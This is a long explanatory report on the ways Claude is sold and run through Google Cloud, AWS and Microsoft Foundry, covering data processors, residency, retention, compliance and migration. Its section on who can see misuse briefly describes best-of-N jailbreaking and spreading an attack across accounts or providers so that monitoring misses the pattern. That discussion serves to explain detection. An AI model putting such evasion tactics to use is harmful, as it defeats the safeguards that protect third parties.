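model = "claude-haiku-4-5@20251001"
```

The first line imports a different client. The second creates the client and sets its project and location. The third puts an @ sign in the model's name, as Google does for models older than Claude 4.6. The code that sends the shopper's question and reads the answer stays the same if it uses only features that both offerings have.

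To move in the other direction, the retailer reverses these edits, but it first needs the marketplace subscription and a workspace. The setting names also differ in TypeScript. The Google-managed client uses `projectId` and `region`, while the July package for the Anthropic-managed offering uses `project` and `location` and adds `workspaceId`. Programmers who write their requests without either client have to change the address, headers and body.

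Installing the package with the command in Anthropic's instructions also upgrades it to the newest version, which can break older programs. Anthropic released version 2.0.0 for Python, which introduced the breaking changes, on 21 October, the day before the launch. A team that hasn't upgraded since then can more easily tell which change caused an error if it upgrades first, checks that everything works, and then changes offerings.

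Features take longer to replace. Imagine that the retailer's program has grown. It keeps the returns policy as a PDF in the Files API, uses web fetch to read couriers' tracking pages, and submits the day's product reviews each night as a batch. On the Google-managed offering, the programmer would have to:

- send the PDF with each question, ideally with prompt caching;
- write code that retrieves the tracking pages, with some protection against malicious addresses;
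- rewrite the nightly job for Google's batch prediction, which has its own way of submitting work and collecting results.

That could easily take days. Going the other way is easier, since the Anthropic-managed offering should accept the simpler methods too, and the programmer can adopt the extra features later. The exception is a program tied to Google's services, such as a database query that calls Claude from inside BigQuery, which a programmer can't move just by swapping one client for another.

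A conversation moved partway through from one offering to the other may lose Claude's earlier reasoning without any error message. Recent Claude models return their reasoning in "thinking blocks", which the program sends back with the next message so that the model can continue where it left off. Blocks from Sonnet 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If any other account sends them, the API drops them and answers anyway. The simplest precaution is to finish old conversations where they began and start new ones on the new service.

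Anthropic has a different Claude Code set-up guide for each offering. A developer can type `/status` in Claude Code to check which offering it is using. If it is using the Google-managed one, `/status` shows "Google Vertex AI" as the provider.

### What customers have said

Anthropic's product page includes statements from two customers of the new offering. One, a maker of AI assistants, wanted new features on the day of release. The other runs Moby, a Claude-based assistant for online shops, and wanted to move access and billing to Google Cloud while still using the Claude API it had built on. It says that prompt caching is central to keeping Moby affordable and that it kept caching after the change.

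Anthropic chose both statements to help sell the service, and neither includes a measurement, but they show two plausible reasons for buying it. The first customer's reason fits what happened with message threads. The second customer's point about caching is a weaker argument for choosing Anthropic's service over Google's, because Google's also has prompt caching. It makes more sense as reassurance for companies that buy directly from Anthropic and worry about losing something when they move to Google Cloud.

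The only number in the page's testimonials comes from a customer of the Google-managed offering, who reports writing code 20 to 30 percent faster with Claude but doesn't explain how this was measured. The figure doesn't show which offering is better, and none of the testimonials compares the two on speed, reliability or cost. A company that already has access to both could compare them fairly cheaply by sending the same few thousand requests to each and recording the delays, errors and charges.

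## Who handles the customer's data and who can detect misuse

Anthropic's *API and data retention* confirms that each company is the data processor for the offering it runs. Each also applies its own rules on storage, deletion and monitoring, and most of the differences below follow from that.

| | Anthropic-managed offering | Google-managed offering |
|---|---|---|
| Data processor | Anthropic | Google |
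| Place of inference | Any country, or the United States only | Any country, the United States or the European Union; named regions for older models |
| Place of storage | United States | The location the customer chooses |
| Usual retention of prompts | Probably 30 days | Depends on Google's terms and settings |
| Zero data retention | On request from Anthropic | Through Google |
| Retention for Fable models | 30 days, held by Anthropic | 30 days, held in Google Cloud |
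| VPC Service Controls | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| FedRAMP High and HIPAA | Unconfirmed | Google claims both |

### Where the data goes

Anthropic says that inference for the Anthropic-managed offering runs on Google Cloud, so Google's machines handle a shopper's question under either arrangement. The retailer instructs Google directly on the Google-managed offering, but on the Anthropic-managed one the retailer instructs Anthropic, which hires Google to supply the computers and instructs Google in turn. European data-protection law treats a company in Google's position in this second case as a sub-processor. Anthropic must therefore bind Google to the same data-protection duties that Anthropic owes the retailer, and remains liable to the retailer if Google breaks them.

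Anthropic's statement covers only inference, and stored data may be elsewhere. All of Anthropic's products send data to Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms and policies. Its *Anthropic Sub-Processors* advises business customers to check how their contracts with Anthropic divide the work among the three. Prompts that a customer sends through its Google Cloud project could therefore be stored at Amazon. A customer who needs stored data to stay with Google should get that commitment from Anthropic in writing, or use the Google-managed offering.

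The Anthropic-managed offering gives customers little choice of country. Anthropic's *Data residency* describes two settings. The first decides where inference runs, and its only values are "global", which is the default, and "us", which costs 10 percent more. The "us" value works only with Claude 4.6 and later, so the retailer's Haiku 4.5 program couldn't use it. An administrator can make a workspace reject any request that would run outside the United States. Each answer also includes a field showing where inference ran, which is useful evidence for an auditor.

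The second setting decides where Anthropic stores data and does related work such as converting images and running code. Its only value is "us". Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* advertises "regional data residency and inference", but it describes Claude across all the major clouds. A customer who wants data stored and processed in Europe has to buy Claude through a platform that offers that.

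The Google-managed offering has an EU endpoint. According to Google Cloud's *Where your data lives and is processed*, data stored on Agent Platform stays in the location the customer chose, whichever endpoint the customer uses. The endpoint determines only where the model runs. A French company could store all its data in Paris and still have its prompts processed on another continent if a programmer left the location set to "global".

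### How long each company keeps prompts

Anthropic applies the same retention policy to the Anthropic-managed offering as to the Claude API, but it describes that policy inconsistently. In one place it says it doesn't keep conversations by default, except on certain models, and in another it calls 30-day retention "standard". The second description is probably right for customers without a special arrangement. When Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for some models in June 2026, it said only customers with zero data retention would be affected, which makes sense only if it was already keeping other customers' prompts for at least that long.

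Under zero data retention, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the answer. Anthropic offers this for Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud, but an existing agreement doesn't carry over to an organisation created through Google Cloud. Anthropic enables zero retention separately for each organisation, even when the same customer owns several.

Suppose a bank has bought Claude directly from Anthropic for a year with zero retention. It then subscribes through Google's marketplace, creates a new organisation and moves its program there. The program works as before, but Anthropic now keeps the bank's prompts under the standard policy until the bank's account team enables zero retention again. The bank should wait for confirmation before it sends any customer data through the new organisation.

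Zero retention also has exceptions. If Anthropic's automated safety systems flag a conversation, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. It may also keep data longer than usual when the law requires it. The agreement doesn't cover work in Anthropic's web console. It also doesn't cover data used by features that need storage, such as batch processing. Anthropic doesn't block these features for customers with zero retention, so a programmer can submit a batch without getting an error message.

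The largest exception is for six powerful models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them as Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 and the restricted Mythos version of each. The list doesn't include Opus, Sonnet or Haiku models. Anthropic requires at least 30 days' retention for the listed models on every platform. A company with zero retention can still use Fable 5.2 by turning on 30-day retention in one workspace and leaving it off in the others. That workspace can't be the default one, which always follows the organisation's setting.

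On the Google-managed offering, the customer arranges retention with Google. Zero retention is possible there too, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* tells customers to enable retention before they use a Covered Model. It says the retained data stays in Google Cloud. Google's rules for its own Gemini models show why a customer should read the settings closely. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes separate retention tiers for ordinary abuse monitoring and for certain advanced models, plus a setting whose default works against zero retention. These details may not all apply to Claude.

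Anthropic's promise not to train models on retained data without the customer's express permission covers the Anthropic-managed offering. On the Google-managed offering, Google's 2024 promise not to share customers' data with model makers should keep prompts out of Anthropic's training data. Google's promise does not cover its own use of the data, which customers should check in their contracts with Google.

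### Certifications and security controls

In July 2026 Google Cloud advertised FedRAMP High and HIPAA coverage for Claude on its platform. FedRAMP is the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, and High is its strictest level. HIPAA is the US law on the privacy of health records. Both claims were about the service that Google runs, and Google made them three months before the Anthropic-managed offering launched. They don't apply to a service with a different operator, even if both use the same data centres, because an assessor also examines the operator's staff, software and procedures.

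The Anthropic-managed offering does not appear to be covered for HIPAA, though the evidence is not conclusive. A US healthcare provider needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with any company that handles patient records on its behalf. Anthropic offers a BAA for the Claude API bought directly and for Claude on Microsoft's cloud. It excludes the Google-managed offering and its own service on Amazon's cloud, and does not list the Anthropic-managed offering as either covered or excluded.

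Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* states that the agreement doesn't apply to services bought through another company's cloud. This seems to exclude the Anthropic-managed offering, which customers buy through Google, although the Microsoft arrangement shows that Anthropic makes exceptions. A US clinic should keep patient records out of the offering unless Anthropic confirms in writing that the BAA covers it.

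The offerings also keep different records for auditors. On the Google-managed offering, customers can turn on request-response logging, which saves prompts and answers. That offering lacks Anthropic's Compliance API, which provides a feed of account activity going back six years. The Anthropic-managed offering should have the API if Anthropic delivers the complete service it promised. The feed doesn't replace a log of prompts, though, so a company that wants the full text may have to save it in its own program, which works on either offering.

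Eligible organisations can encrypt the data Anthropic retains with their own keys and get a log of when Anthropic's staff access it. A customer can make the stored data unreadable by withdrawing its key. This doesn't hide prompts during inference, because the model has to read them. Google sells customer-managed keys for many of its cloud services, and a buyer of the Google-managed offering should check which stored data those keys cover.

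VPC Service Controls are a clearer advantage for Google. ERP Today's *Managed Claude on Google Cloud Shows the Model-Governance War Is Heating Up* lists them among the existing cloud controls that companies can apply to Claude on Agent Platform. The Anthropic-managed offering isn't part of Agent Platform, so a boundary around Agent Platform resources wouldn't automatically include it. A company that relies on such a boundary should test whether its programs can reach Anthropic's service and, if they can, ask its security team whether prompts may leave by that route.

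### Who can see misuse

A provider can detect some attacks only by keeping requests for a while and looking for patterns among them, rather than just checking each one as it arrives. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Any one of them may look like a clumsy question, but the whole series is easy to recognize as an attack. Anthropic justifies retention on Covered Models by citing best-of-N jailbreaking, state espionage and data extortion. In the last two, an attacker may spread the work over many innocent-looking requests.

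On the Anthropic-managed offering, Anthropic's classifiers (programs that sort requests into harmful and harmless) examine traffic as it arrives, and its automated systems can scan whatever data Anthropic retains. By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations, but if the automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. Google controls sign-in and billing, so it can presumably see who is using the service and how much, but that reveals little about what they are asking for.

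On the Google-managed offering, Google has the prompts and Anthropic ordinarily doesn't, so Anthropic depends more on Google and the customer to notice abuse. Anthropic recommends that customers keep at least the last 30 days of logs to understand their activity and investigate possible misuse, and Google Cloud also recommends 30-day logging. Customers have to turn on logging themselves. If the retailer hasn't, and someone reports that its shopping assistant has been writing phishing emails, the retailer may have no record of who asked for them.

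Covered Models complicate this division. Anthropic says its policies for these models, including automated review of retained data, apply on every platform. It also says that data retained on Agent Platform stays in Google Cloud. Both can be true if the review takes place inside Google's systems, but it is less clear which company runs the review and whether Anthropic's staff would ever see a flagged conversation. A customer who chose Google to keep its prompts away from Anthropic should ask Google about this before enabling Fable 5.2.

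Customers objected to the 30-day rule. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that businesses had found it hard to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information. Anthropic conceded by letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention, but only for a limited time and in their own internal applications. The article's headline overstates the change, because 30 days is still the default for all six models, including Fable 5.2, which came out two months after the article.

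That option is meant to last until customers can move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. The system monitors use automatically and lets customers keep the monitored data in cloud storage they control. This is a sensible compromise when the threat is a rogue employee or a thief with a stolen password, since the customer and Anthropic both want to catch that person. It may work less well when the customer is the attacker, or when an attacker spreads requests across many customers' accounts so that no single company can see the whole pattern. Anthropic can reduce the first risk by vetting customers, but the second will depend on what information the monitoring sends back to Anthropic.

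The same problem exists, on a smaller scale, between the two Google Cloud offerings. An attacker who divides a campaign between them leaves part of the evidence with Anthropic and part with Google. Keeping data private from the model's maker makes this kind of misuse harder to detect, though for a business with confidential records and honest users, the resulting harm falls mostly on other people.

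Customers can also be the victims of misuse. menow.fr's *Des accès à l’IA volés puis revendus* describes a Google investigation, published on 2 November 2026, into criminals who hijack companies' cloud accounts and resell the access to AI models. In some cases charges passed $100,000 a day, and they reached a total of $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Both offerings accept Google credentials, so a thief who steals an identity with the right role could run up a bill on either. The customer knows its normal usage better than Google or Anthropic does, and a spending alert may reveal the theft sooner than a content filter, because the buyers' requests may be ordinary.

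### A European hospital

Suppose a hospital in Munich wants Claude to summarise discharge letters, but the hospital's rules require patient data to be processed and stored within the European Union. The Anthropic-managed offering can't meet those rules. Inference would run either in the United States or wherever Anthropic had capacity, and any stored data would be in the United States. Zero retention would solve the storage problem, but the hospital still couldn't restrict inference to the EU.

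The Google-managed offering can meet the rules if the hospital sets it up carefully. The hospital would:

- use the EU multi-region endpoint and block the global one for the whole organisation;
- choose Opus 5.5 over Fable 5.2, since Opus has no compulsory retention, and arrange zero retention with Google;
- store its own logs in an EU location and limit who can read them.

The third step involves a compromise, because 30 days of logs would help the hospital investigate a member of staff who used Claude to look into a neighbour's illness, but would also create a new collection of patient records that the hospital has to protect and eventually delete. Zero retention at Google doesn't affect the logs, because they belong to the hospital. The hospital could reasonably keep the full text for 30 days and let only its data-protection officer open it.

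If the hospital later decides it needs Fable 5.2, it should first ask Google where in the EU it would store the retained prompts and who could review them. If the hospital's rules require processing in Germany alone, the EU endpoint isn't enough. Google's HIPAA coverage is irrelevant to this hospital, which has to satisfy European and German law.

### A software start-up

Now take a ten-person company in Texas that sells a tool for reviewing contracts. It competes on features, has Google Cloud credits to use up and has no residency rules. The Anthropic-managed offering suits it better, because it can use message threads and Claude Managed Agents without building substitutes. In exchange, Anthropic holds more of its data, and for longer, as the start-up adopts more features:

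| Feature | What Anthropic holds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Message threads | The conversation, in memory only | Up to an hour after last use |
| Message Batches API | The submitted job | 29 days |
| Code execution | Data in the container where the code runs | Up to 30 days |
| Files API | The file | Until deletion or an expiry date |
| Claude Managed Agents | The full transcript of each session | Until the customer deletes it |

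This may be fine until the start-up's first large client asks for zero retention. Anthropic can enable it, but the only feature in the table that qualifies is a version of Managed Agents that customers host themselves. The start-up would have to rebuild part of its product for that client or persuade the client to accept some storage. It would also have to send requests from users' web browsers through its own server instead of directly to Claude, because Anthropic rejects direct browser requests from organisations with zero retention.

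The start-up could save itself trouble by separating its basic job, reading a contract and returning comments, from the features that store data. The basic job can run on Opus 5.5 with zero retention, while the start-up's programmers use Fable 5.2 in a second workspace with 30-day retention. If a hospital in Munich becomes a client, the start-up can run the basic job for it on the Google-managed offering with few code changes.

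### What the invoice leaves out

In *The part people will miss when they buy “Claude on Google Cloud”*, posted on 24 October, the blogger claudenews (2026) warned that many teams would see only the same product with easier billing. The blogger argued that customers can't tell from the invoice alone who runs inference, where their data is stored or which retention rules apply. The post was a comment on a developer's article that urged buyers to check who runs their requests.

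The warning is fair because Google bills for both offerings, and a finance department that already trusts Google may not ask anything else. Even an invoice with the exact product name wouldn't show where the data is stored. Press coverage can add to the confusion. ERP Today used the phrase "Managed Claude on Google Cloud" in its headline about the service Google runs, and a reader who finds the article now could easily think it is about the one Anthropic runs.

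Anthropic's documentation answers much of the criticism for anyone who reads it. It names the processor for each offering and says that a new organisation doesn't inherit zero retention. Its Claude Code instructions for the Google-managed offering open with a notice that there are two services and a link for finding out which one the reader is using. The documentation is weaker on storage and health records. A customer can't tell from the retention and residency pages which company's data centres hold its stored prompts, or whether Anthropic's BAA covers them.

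claudenews also recommends a test that doesn't depend on anyone's documentation. A team creates a made-up customer record, runs it through its program and inspects what the program sends. A recruitment tool may need only a CV and a job description, but send the applicant's whole profile because that was easier to code. Removing the extra fields reduces what either company can store, and it leaves less to review if the team later changes offerings.

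## The earlier arrangement at Amazon

Amazon's customers could buy an Anthropic-run version of Claude five months before Google's could. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced the general availability of this version, called Claude Platform on AWS, on 11 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). Customers reach it through their AWS accounts. No other cloud provider offered the native Claude Platform at the time. The AWS service was probably the model for the Google version, which Anthropic first planned to call Claude Platform on Google Cloud and which uses the same kind of workspace identifier.

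AWS already sold Claude through Amazon Bedrock, its service for using AI models from several companies. Amazon runs Claude there and processes the data. More than 100,000 customers use Claude on Bedrock, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic brings native Claude Platform into AWS accounts*. AWS still sells Claude through Bedrock alongside the newer service.

### Signing in with Amazon credentials

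A customer signs up in the AWS Console, the website where companies manage their Amazon services. Amazon sets up a subscription through AWS Marketplace, and the customer then creates an Anthropic organisation and a workspace. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Platform on AWS*, a customer can't convert an existing organisation, so it has to recreate its workspaces, keys and settings in a new one. It can keep both running while it moves its programs across.

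Each workspace belongs to one AWS region, a group of data centres in one area, such as Frankfurt or Ohio. Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples uses this service for its parcel questions. A request goes through four steps:

1. The program's client, AnthropicAWS, signs the request with the program's Amazon credentials, adds the workspace's identifier and sends it to Amazon's gateway in that region.
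2. The gateway checks the signature and whether the program has permission in IAM to use the workspace.
3. The gateway obtains an identity token for the program from another Amazon service and forwards it to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic runs the model and returns the answer in Claude API format.

The third step fails until an administrator turns on a setting called outbound web identity federation, which is off by default in every AWS account. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* called this the most common set-up error.

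Programs can use an API key instead of signing each request. The customer creates keys in the AWS Console, and keys from a direct Anthropic account don't work. AWS also publishes software that generates temporary keys, which last 12 hours at most. Temporary keys suit a tool that can't sign requests itself, but AWS's *Authentication* treats signing as the main method.

IAM replaces Anthropic's lists of workspace members. As AWS explains, an administrator writes a policy that allows an identity to take certain actions in certain workspaces. The retailer could let its website send Claude questions but not submit batches. A company with zero data retention could use such a policy to stop programmers from submitting batches, because zero retention doesn't cover them.

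### The bill and the audit trail

Amazon sends one monthly invoice, and the spending counts towards the customer's AWS commitment. Anthropic prices usage in Claude Consumption Units, which customers pay for after use. Amazon's cost tool shows the units as a single line, so customers have to look in the Claude Console, Anthropic's website for managing the service, to see how much they spent on each model, such as Opus or Haiku.

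A discount negotiated for Bedrock doesn't carry over to Claude Platform on AWS. A new discount applies only from the day the customer accepts it, so a customer who wants it to cover all usage has to accept it before sending the first request.

CloudTrail, Amazon's log of activity in a customer's account, can record every request to the service. By default it records only management events, such as the creation of a workspace. Prompts sent to Claude are data events, which the customer has to turn on and pay extra to log. If a thief used the retailer's credentials to send Claude thousands of prompts, CloudTrail would not record them under the default settings.

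AWS warns that CloudTrail also doesn't record what people do inside the Claude Console after they sign in, and recommends the Console's own audit logs for that. A security team therefore has to collect records from both companies. Each answer includes two identifiers to help with this, one for searching CloudTrail and one for contacting Anthropic support.

### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

The choice between the two Amazon services is close to the choice between the two at Google.

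| | Claude Platform on AWS | Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the service | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Processes the data | Anthropic | Amazon |
| Sets rate limits | Anthropic | Amazon |
| New features | Usually the same day as the Claude API | On Amazon's schedule |
| Place of inference | Any country, or the United States only | One region, a wider territory or any country, depending on the model |
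| Anthropic organisation | Required | Not required |
| Client | AnthropicAWS | AnthropicBedrockMantle or AnthropicBedrock |

Bedrock has two clients because it has two interfaces for Claude. The older interface uses Amazon's own request formats, while the newer one accepts nearly the same requests as the Claude API. The newer interface opened to all Bedrock customers on 16 April 2026, less than a month before Claude Platform on AWS launched. Anthropic said it ran on Amazon's infrastructure with "zero operator access", which presumably means that the staff who operate the machines can't read customers' data.

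A program on the newer interface is easier to move to Claude Platform on AWS than one on the older interface. The programmer changes the client, the address, the model names and the name used in signing, and adds a workspace. A program on the older interface also needs new code to build requests and read responses.

Anthropic recommends Bedrock to organisations that need Amazon to be their only data processor. It also recommends Bedrock to those that need HIPAA readiness or US government approval at FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5 (the last two are Defense Department security levels). AWS calls Claude Platform on AWS a third-party offering and makes customers solely responsible for checking that it meets their legal requirements. A bank that has already approved AWS as a supplier would still have to assess Anthropic.

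Control over where data is processed is another reason to choose Bedrock. AWS's *Regional availability by models* recommends processing in a single region for the strictest rules, and routing within a wider territory for rules such as the European Union's. Some models don't have every option, so a buyer has to check the model it plans to use. The Munich hospital from the previous section could consider Bedrock for the same reason it would choose Google's own service, but it couldn't use Claude Platform on AWS.

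The two Amazon services have separate computing capacity, so a company can send requests to one when the other is overloaded. But switching also changes who processes the data. If the bank's program moved automatically from Bedrock to Claude Platform on AWS during a busy hour, the bank's prompts would go to Anthropic, perhaps without anyone at the bank having agreed.

### What was on offer at launch

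Claude Platform on AWS launched with most of the features the Google-managed offering lacks, including Claude Managed Agents, code execution, web fetch, the Files API, Agent Skills and the MCP connector. Several of these features were still in beta. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* listed three models: Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

Amazon's announcement named 17 regions (its list has 18 entries, but Melbourne appears twice). Seven were in Europe, five in Asia and Australia, three in the United States, and one each in Canada and Brazil. By June the service supported every commercial AWS region.

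The region determines which gateway receives a request and where Amazon keeps the related permissions, audit records and billing, but not where Claude runs, so the list of regions could easily mislead a buyer. Customers had the same choice between global and US-only inference that Anthropic later offered on Google Cloud, with the same surcharge. A German company could create a workspace in Frankfurt and have its prompts processed in Ohio. AWS acknowledged this limit by recommending the service to customers without specific regional data-residency requirements.

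AWS also said that Anthropic would process customer data "outside the AWS security boundary". At first, this could mean outside Amazon's data centres. In June, Anthropic warned that data might not be stored in AWS and that inference might run on Anthropic's "primary cloud", which it didn't name. Customers could therefore sign in with Amazon credentials and pay Amazon for answers generated on machines that Amazon didn't run.

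### What has changed since May

Anthropic has since moved the service onto Amazon's infrastructure, at least for newer customers. By November, it said it used AWS to handle requests, run inference and store workspace content such as prompts, outputs and files. For workspaces created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic might still do all of this elsewhere.

A customer with an older workspace that wants its data in AWS could create a new workspace and move its programs there. Changing the identifier in a program is simple, but files, Skills and batches belong to a particular workspace, so the customer would probably have to upload them again or recreate them. The customer should also ask Anthropic what happens to the data in the old workspace.

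After the move, the service still differs from Bedrock because Anthropic remains the data processor and its terms still apply. A company that chose Bedrock because of its contract with Amazon therefore has no new reason to switch.

Anthropic has also filled several gaps in features and controls:

- **Agents:** On 29 May Anthropic added agents that work in groups and agents that run their tools on the customer's own machines. Scheduled agents followed on 14 October.
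- **Audit:** The Compliance API's activity feed arrived on 9 June.
- **Spending:** Customers had to rely on Amazon's billing controls in June, but by November they could set monthly limits in the Claude Console.
- **Rate limits:** New customers still start on the lowest tier, but they can now move up automatically as they build a record of paid invoices.
- **Encryption:** Customers can encrypt stored data with keys they hold at Amazon.

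The spending limits can't stop a theft immediately because the figures lag by about two hours, and the customer pays for any excess. Some of the thefts that Google investigated reached $100,000 a day. At that rate, a thief could add more than $8,000 to the bill before the limit took effect.

These dates also show how well Anthropic has kept its launch promise that all new features would reach Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as the Claude API. Its record with models is good. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 all arrived on their release days, although they reached Bedrock on those days too. Features have been less consistent. Message threads were available immediately in November, but scheduled agents came to AWS four months after direct customers got them. Anthropic's documentation now says, more accurately, that new models and features "typically" arrive the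 same day.

In November the service still had no fast mode, no interface compatible with software written for OpenAI's models and no HIPAA coverage. An agent could run for only six hours without a message from a user, and then had to wait for one. Direct customers have no such limit. A long job started in the evening could be paused by morning unless the company's program sent the agent a message overnight.

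### How the Amazon and Google Cloud versions differ

The two Anthropic-run services divide the work between Anthropic and the cloud provider in the same way, and neither can restrict inference to Europe.

The clearest difference between the Google and Amazon versions used to be where inference runs. Anthropic says that inference for the Google version runs on Google Cloud, whereas inference for the Amazon version could originally run outside AWS. Anthropic changed this for new Amazon workspaces before the Google version launched in October. A company that signs up for either service now should get inference on the cloud of the provider it pays, and the difference remains only for Amazon workspaces created before 18 September.

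This conclusion is a little less certain for Amazon. Anthropic's documentation still says that requests with the "global" setting can go to any data centre Anthropic operates, and that parts of the service may change without notice. The first statement could be consistent with running on AWS if Anthropic counts the Amazon machines it uses as its own, or it could be left over from the earlier arrangement. A customer whose rules forbid processing outside AWS should ask for a contractual commitment.

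Anthropic says it stores the content of newer workspaces in the Amazon version on AWS infrastructure, but it makes no comparable statement about the Google version. Both versions probably store content in the United States.

Sign-in is a smaller difference. The Amazon version accepts API keys as well as signed requests, while the client Anthropic published for Google in July ignores Anthropic API keys and uses Google's access tokens. The Amazon version therefore works with more tools, but customers have to protect any long-lasting keys they create. Anthropic may have added another sign-in method on Google Cloud since July.

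Fast mode is the best-documented difference in features. Customers of the Google version could use it with Opus 5.5 from the first day, while customers of the Amazon version still couldn't in November. It is less clear whether the Google version shares Amazon's other gaps. Some, such as the lack of Anthropic's tools for managing members, follow from using a cloud provider's IAM and probably apply to Google as well. The six-hour limit on agents might come from the way Amazon handles sign-in, in which case Google's customers may have a different limit or none. A company planning to run agents overnight on Google Cloud can check whether the six-hour limit applies by running a test agent for seven hours.

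## The different division of work at Microsoft

Google and Amazon each run one version of Claude themselves and sell another that Anthropic runs. In Microsoft Foundry, the service for building AI applications on Microsoft's Azure cloud, Anthropic runs all the Claude models, and customers choose whose infrastructure the models run on.

Microsoft first offered Claude through Foundry in November 2025, as a preview that ran on Anthropic's infrastructure. On 29 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced the general availability of Claude in Foundry, now hosted on Azure. Microsoft named Anthropic as the operator, the data processor and the provider of the service-level agreement, the contract that defines how reliable the service will be. Anthropic kept the preview version as a second option, called "hosted on Anthropic".

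### The two hosting options

| | Hosted on Azure | Hosted on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the service | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Processes the data | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Infrastructure | Azure | Anthropic's, possibly outside Azure |
| Claude models in November 2026 | 7 | 18 |
| Place of inference | Any country, or the United States only | Any country |
| Files API, Agent Skills, code execution, programmatic tool calling | No | Yes |
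| Web search and web fetch | Basic versions | Newer versions too |
| Fast mode | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |

Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* recommends Azure hosting for most work. Azure hosts seven models: the three newest versions of Opus, the two newest of Sonnet, and the two newest of Haiku. The Fable and Mythos models run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

Anthropic said in *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* that it aimed to give both options the same models and features over time. Azure hosting started with two models, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5. In July, Microsoft's catalogue page *claude-opus-5* still directed customers to the Anthropic-hosted version for web search, file storage or structured outputs (answers in a fixed data format). By late November, Azure hosting had basic web search, and Anthropic's list of missing features still included the Files API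 but not structured outputs.

Anthropic operates both versions, so the remaining differences most likely come from the machines each version runs on. Anthropic would have to set up its file storage and code execution again in Azure.

Both Foundry options lack some features, including Claude Managed Agents, the Message Batches API and the Compliance API. The Google-managed offering lacks the same three, probably because Google would have to build or host them. That can't be the reason in Foundry, so the fact that Anthropic runs the Anthropic-managed offering on Google Cloud doesn't guarantee that its customers have a particular feature.

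Fast mode for Fable 5.2 may have been missing from the Anthropic-managed offering at first, but Anthropic's *Pricing* listed it there by 13 November, four days after the mode launched.

### Choosing a host and signing in

A customer first creates a Foundry resource, which holds security and billing settings, then adds a deployment, which makes one model available to the customer's programs. The instructions don't require an Anthropic account, unlike those for Anthropic's services at Google and Amazon.

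The customer chooses the host from a menu labelled "Model version" while creating the deployment. For Opus 5 in July, Version 2 ran on Azure and Version 1 on Anthropic's infrastructure. A programmer could easily mistake the menu for a choice between an older and a newer model. The default is Azure hosting if the model has both options.

Suppose the retailer from the earlier examples deploys Haiku 5.5 on Azure. Its program sends each shopper's question to this address:

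`https://{resource}.services.ai.azure.com/anthropic/v1/messages`

The address has the same form for both options, and the request's `model` field holds the deployment's name. To change hosts, the retailer creates a second deployment and puts its name in the program. If both deployments are in the same resource, the address and credentials stay the same, so changing only that name can send shoppers' questions outside Azure. The retailer would be wise to include the host in each deployment's name, because it can't rename a deployment later.

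Programs can sign in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. As on Google Cloud, the program needs a suitable role, such as Foundry User, and sends a temporary token with its requests. Anthropic's client for Foundry, AnthropicFoundry, can get the token through a Microsoft code library. The client also accepts API keys, but the Mythos models require Entra ID.

Besides checking identities and sending bills, Microsoft handles customers' requests for higher rate limits through Azure, whereas Anthropic sets the limits for its service on Amazon's cloud. In June, before general availability, Microsoft listed a limit of 40 requests a minute for each Opus model on pay-as-you-go subscriptions, 80 for Sonnet and Haiku, and none for Fable 5. After the launch, two customers quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) complained that they still had to request capacity through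 a form and hope for approval. Model retirement dates follow Anthropic's schedule for the Claude API.

### Where prompts go and who keeps them

With Azure hosting, Azure's machines handle a request from its arrival to the model's answer, according to Tech Wire Asia (2026). If Anthropic retains any prompts or answers, it stores them in Azure too. It keeps some records, such as safety scores and billing data, on its own systems elsewhere, but these contain no prompts or answers.

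In July InfoQ concluded from Microsoft's documentation that prompts flagged by Anthropic's safety systems could leave Azure for review. Anthropic now says it stores flagged content in Azure too. That should reassure customers worried about where their data is stored, but not those who object to Anthropic's staff reading it. Microsoft adds little monitoring of its own by default. In May it warned that Foundry had no built-in content filter for Claude and told customers to set up their own.

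With Anthropic hosting, prompts may leave Azure altogether and go to rented machines, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that when Microsoft's Copilot assistant used Claude, Microsoft sent data to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres. If the Anthropic-hosted option in Foundry works the same way, a company could sign in through Microsoft and pay Microsoft while its prompts are processed in a Google data centre.

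Customers who choose Azure hosting can limit inference to the United States for 10 percent more. Otherwise, it can run in any country. Microsoft promises "full Azure data residency for inference processing" on its catalogue page for Opus 5, but this means only that inference stays on Azure, which has data centres around the world.

Foundry had no European zone for Claude at launch, and still had none in late November. A Foundry address in Sweden doesn't guarantee inference in Europe, because Microsoft can send the request elsewhere. A consultant quoted by InfoQ said a large Dutch bank had banned Claude in Foundry for this reason. In July Anthropic listed European processing in Foundry as "Coming 2026". The Munich hospital from the earlier example would still have to use Google's or Amazon's own service.

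InfoQ also pointed out that Anthropic is subject to the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. This is a weaker reason to prefer a model run by Microsoft, because Microsoft is an American company too.

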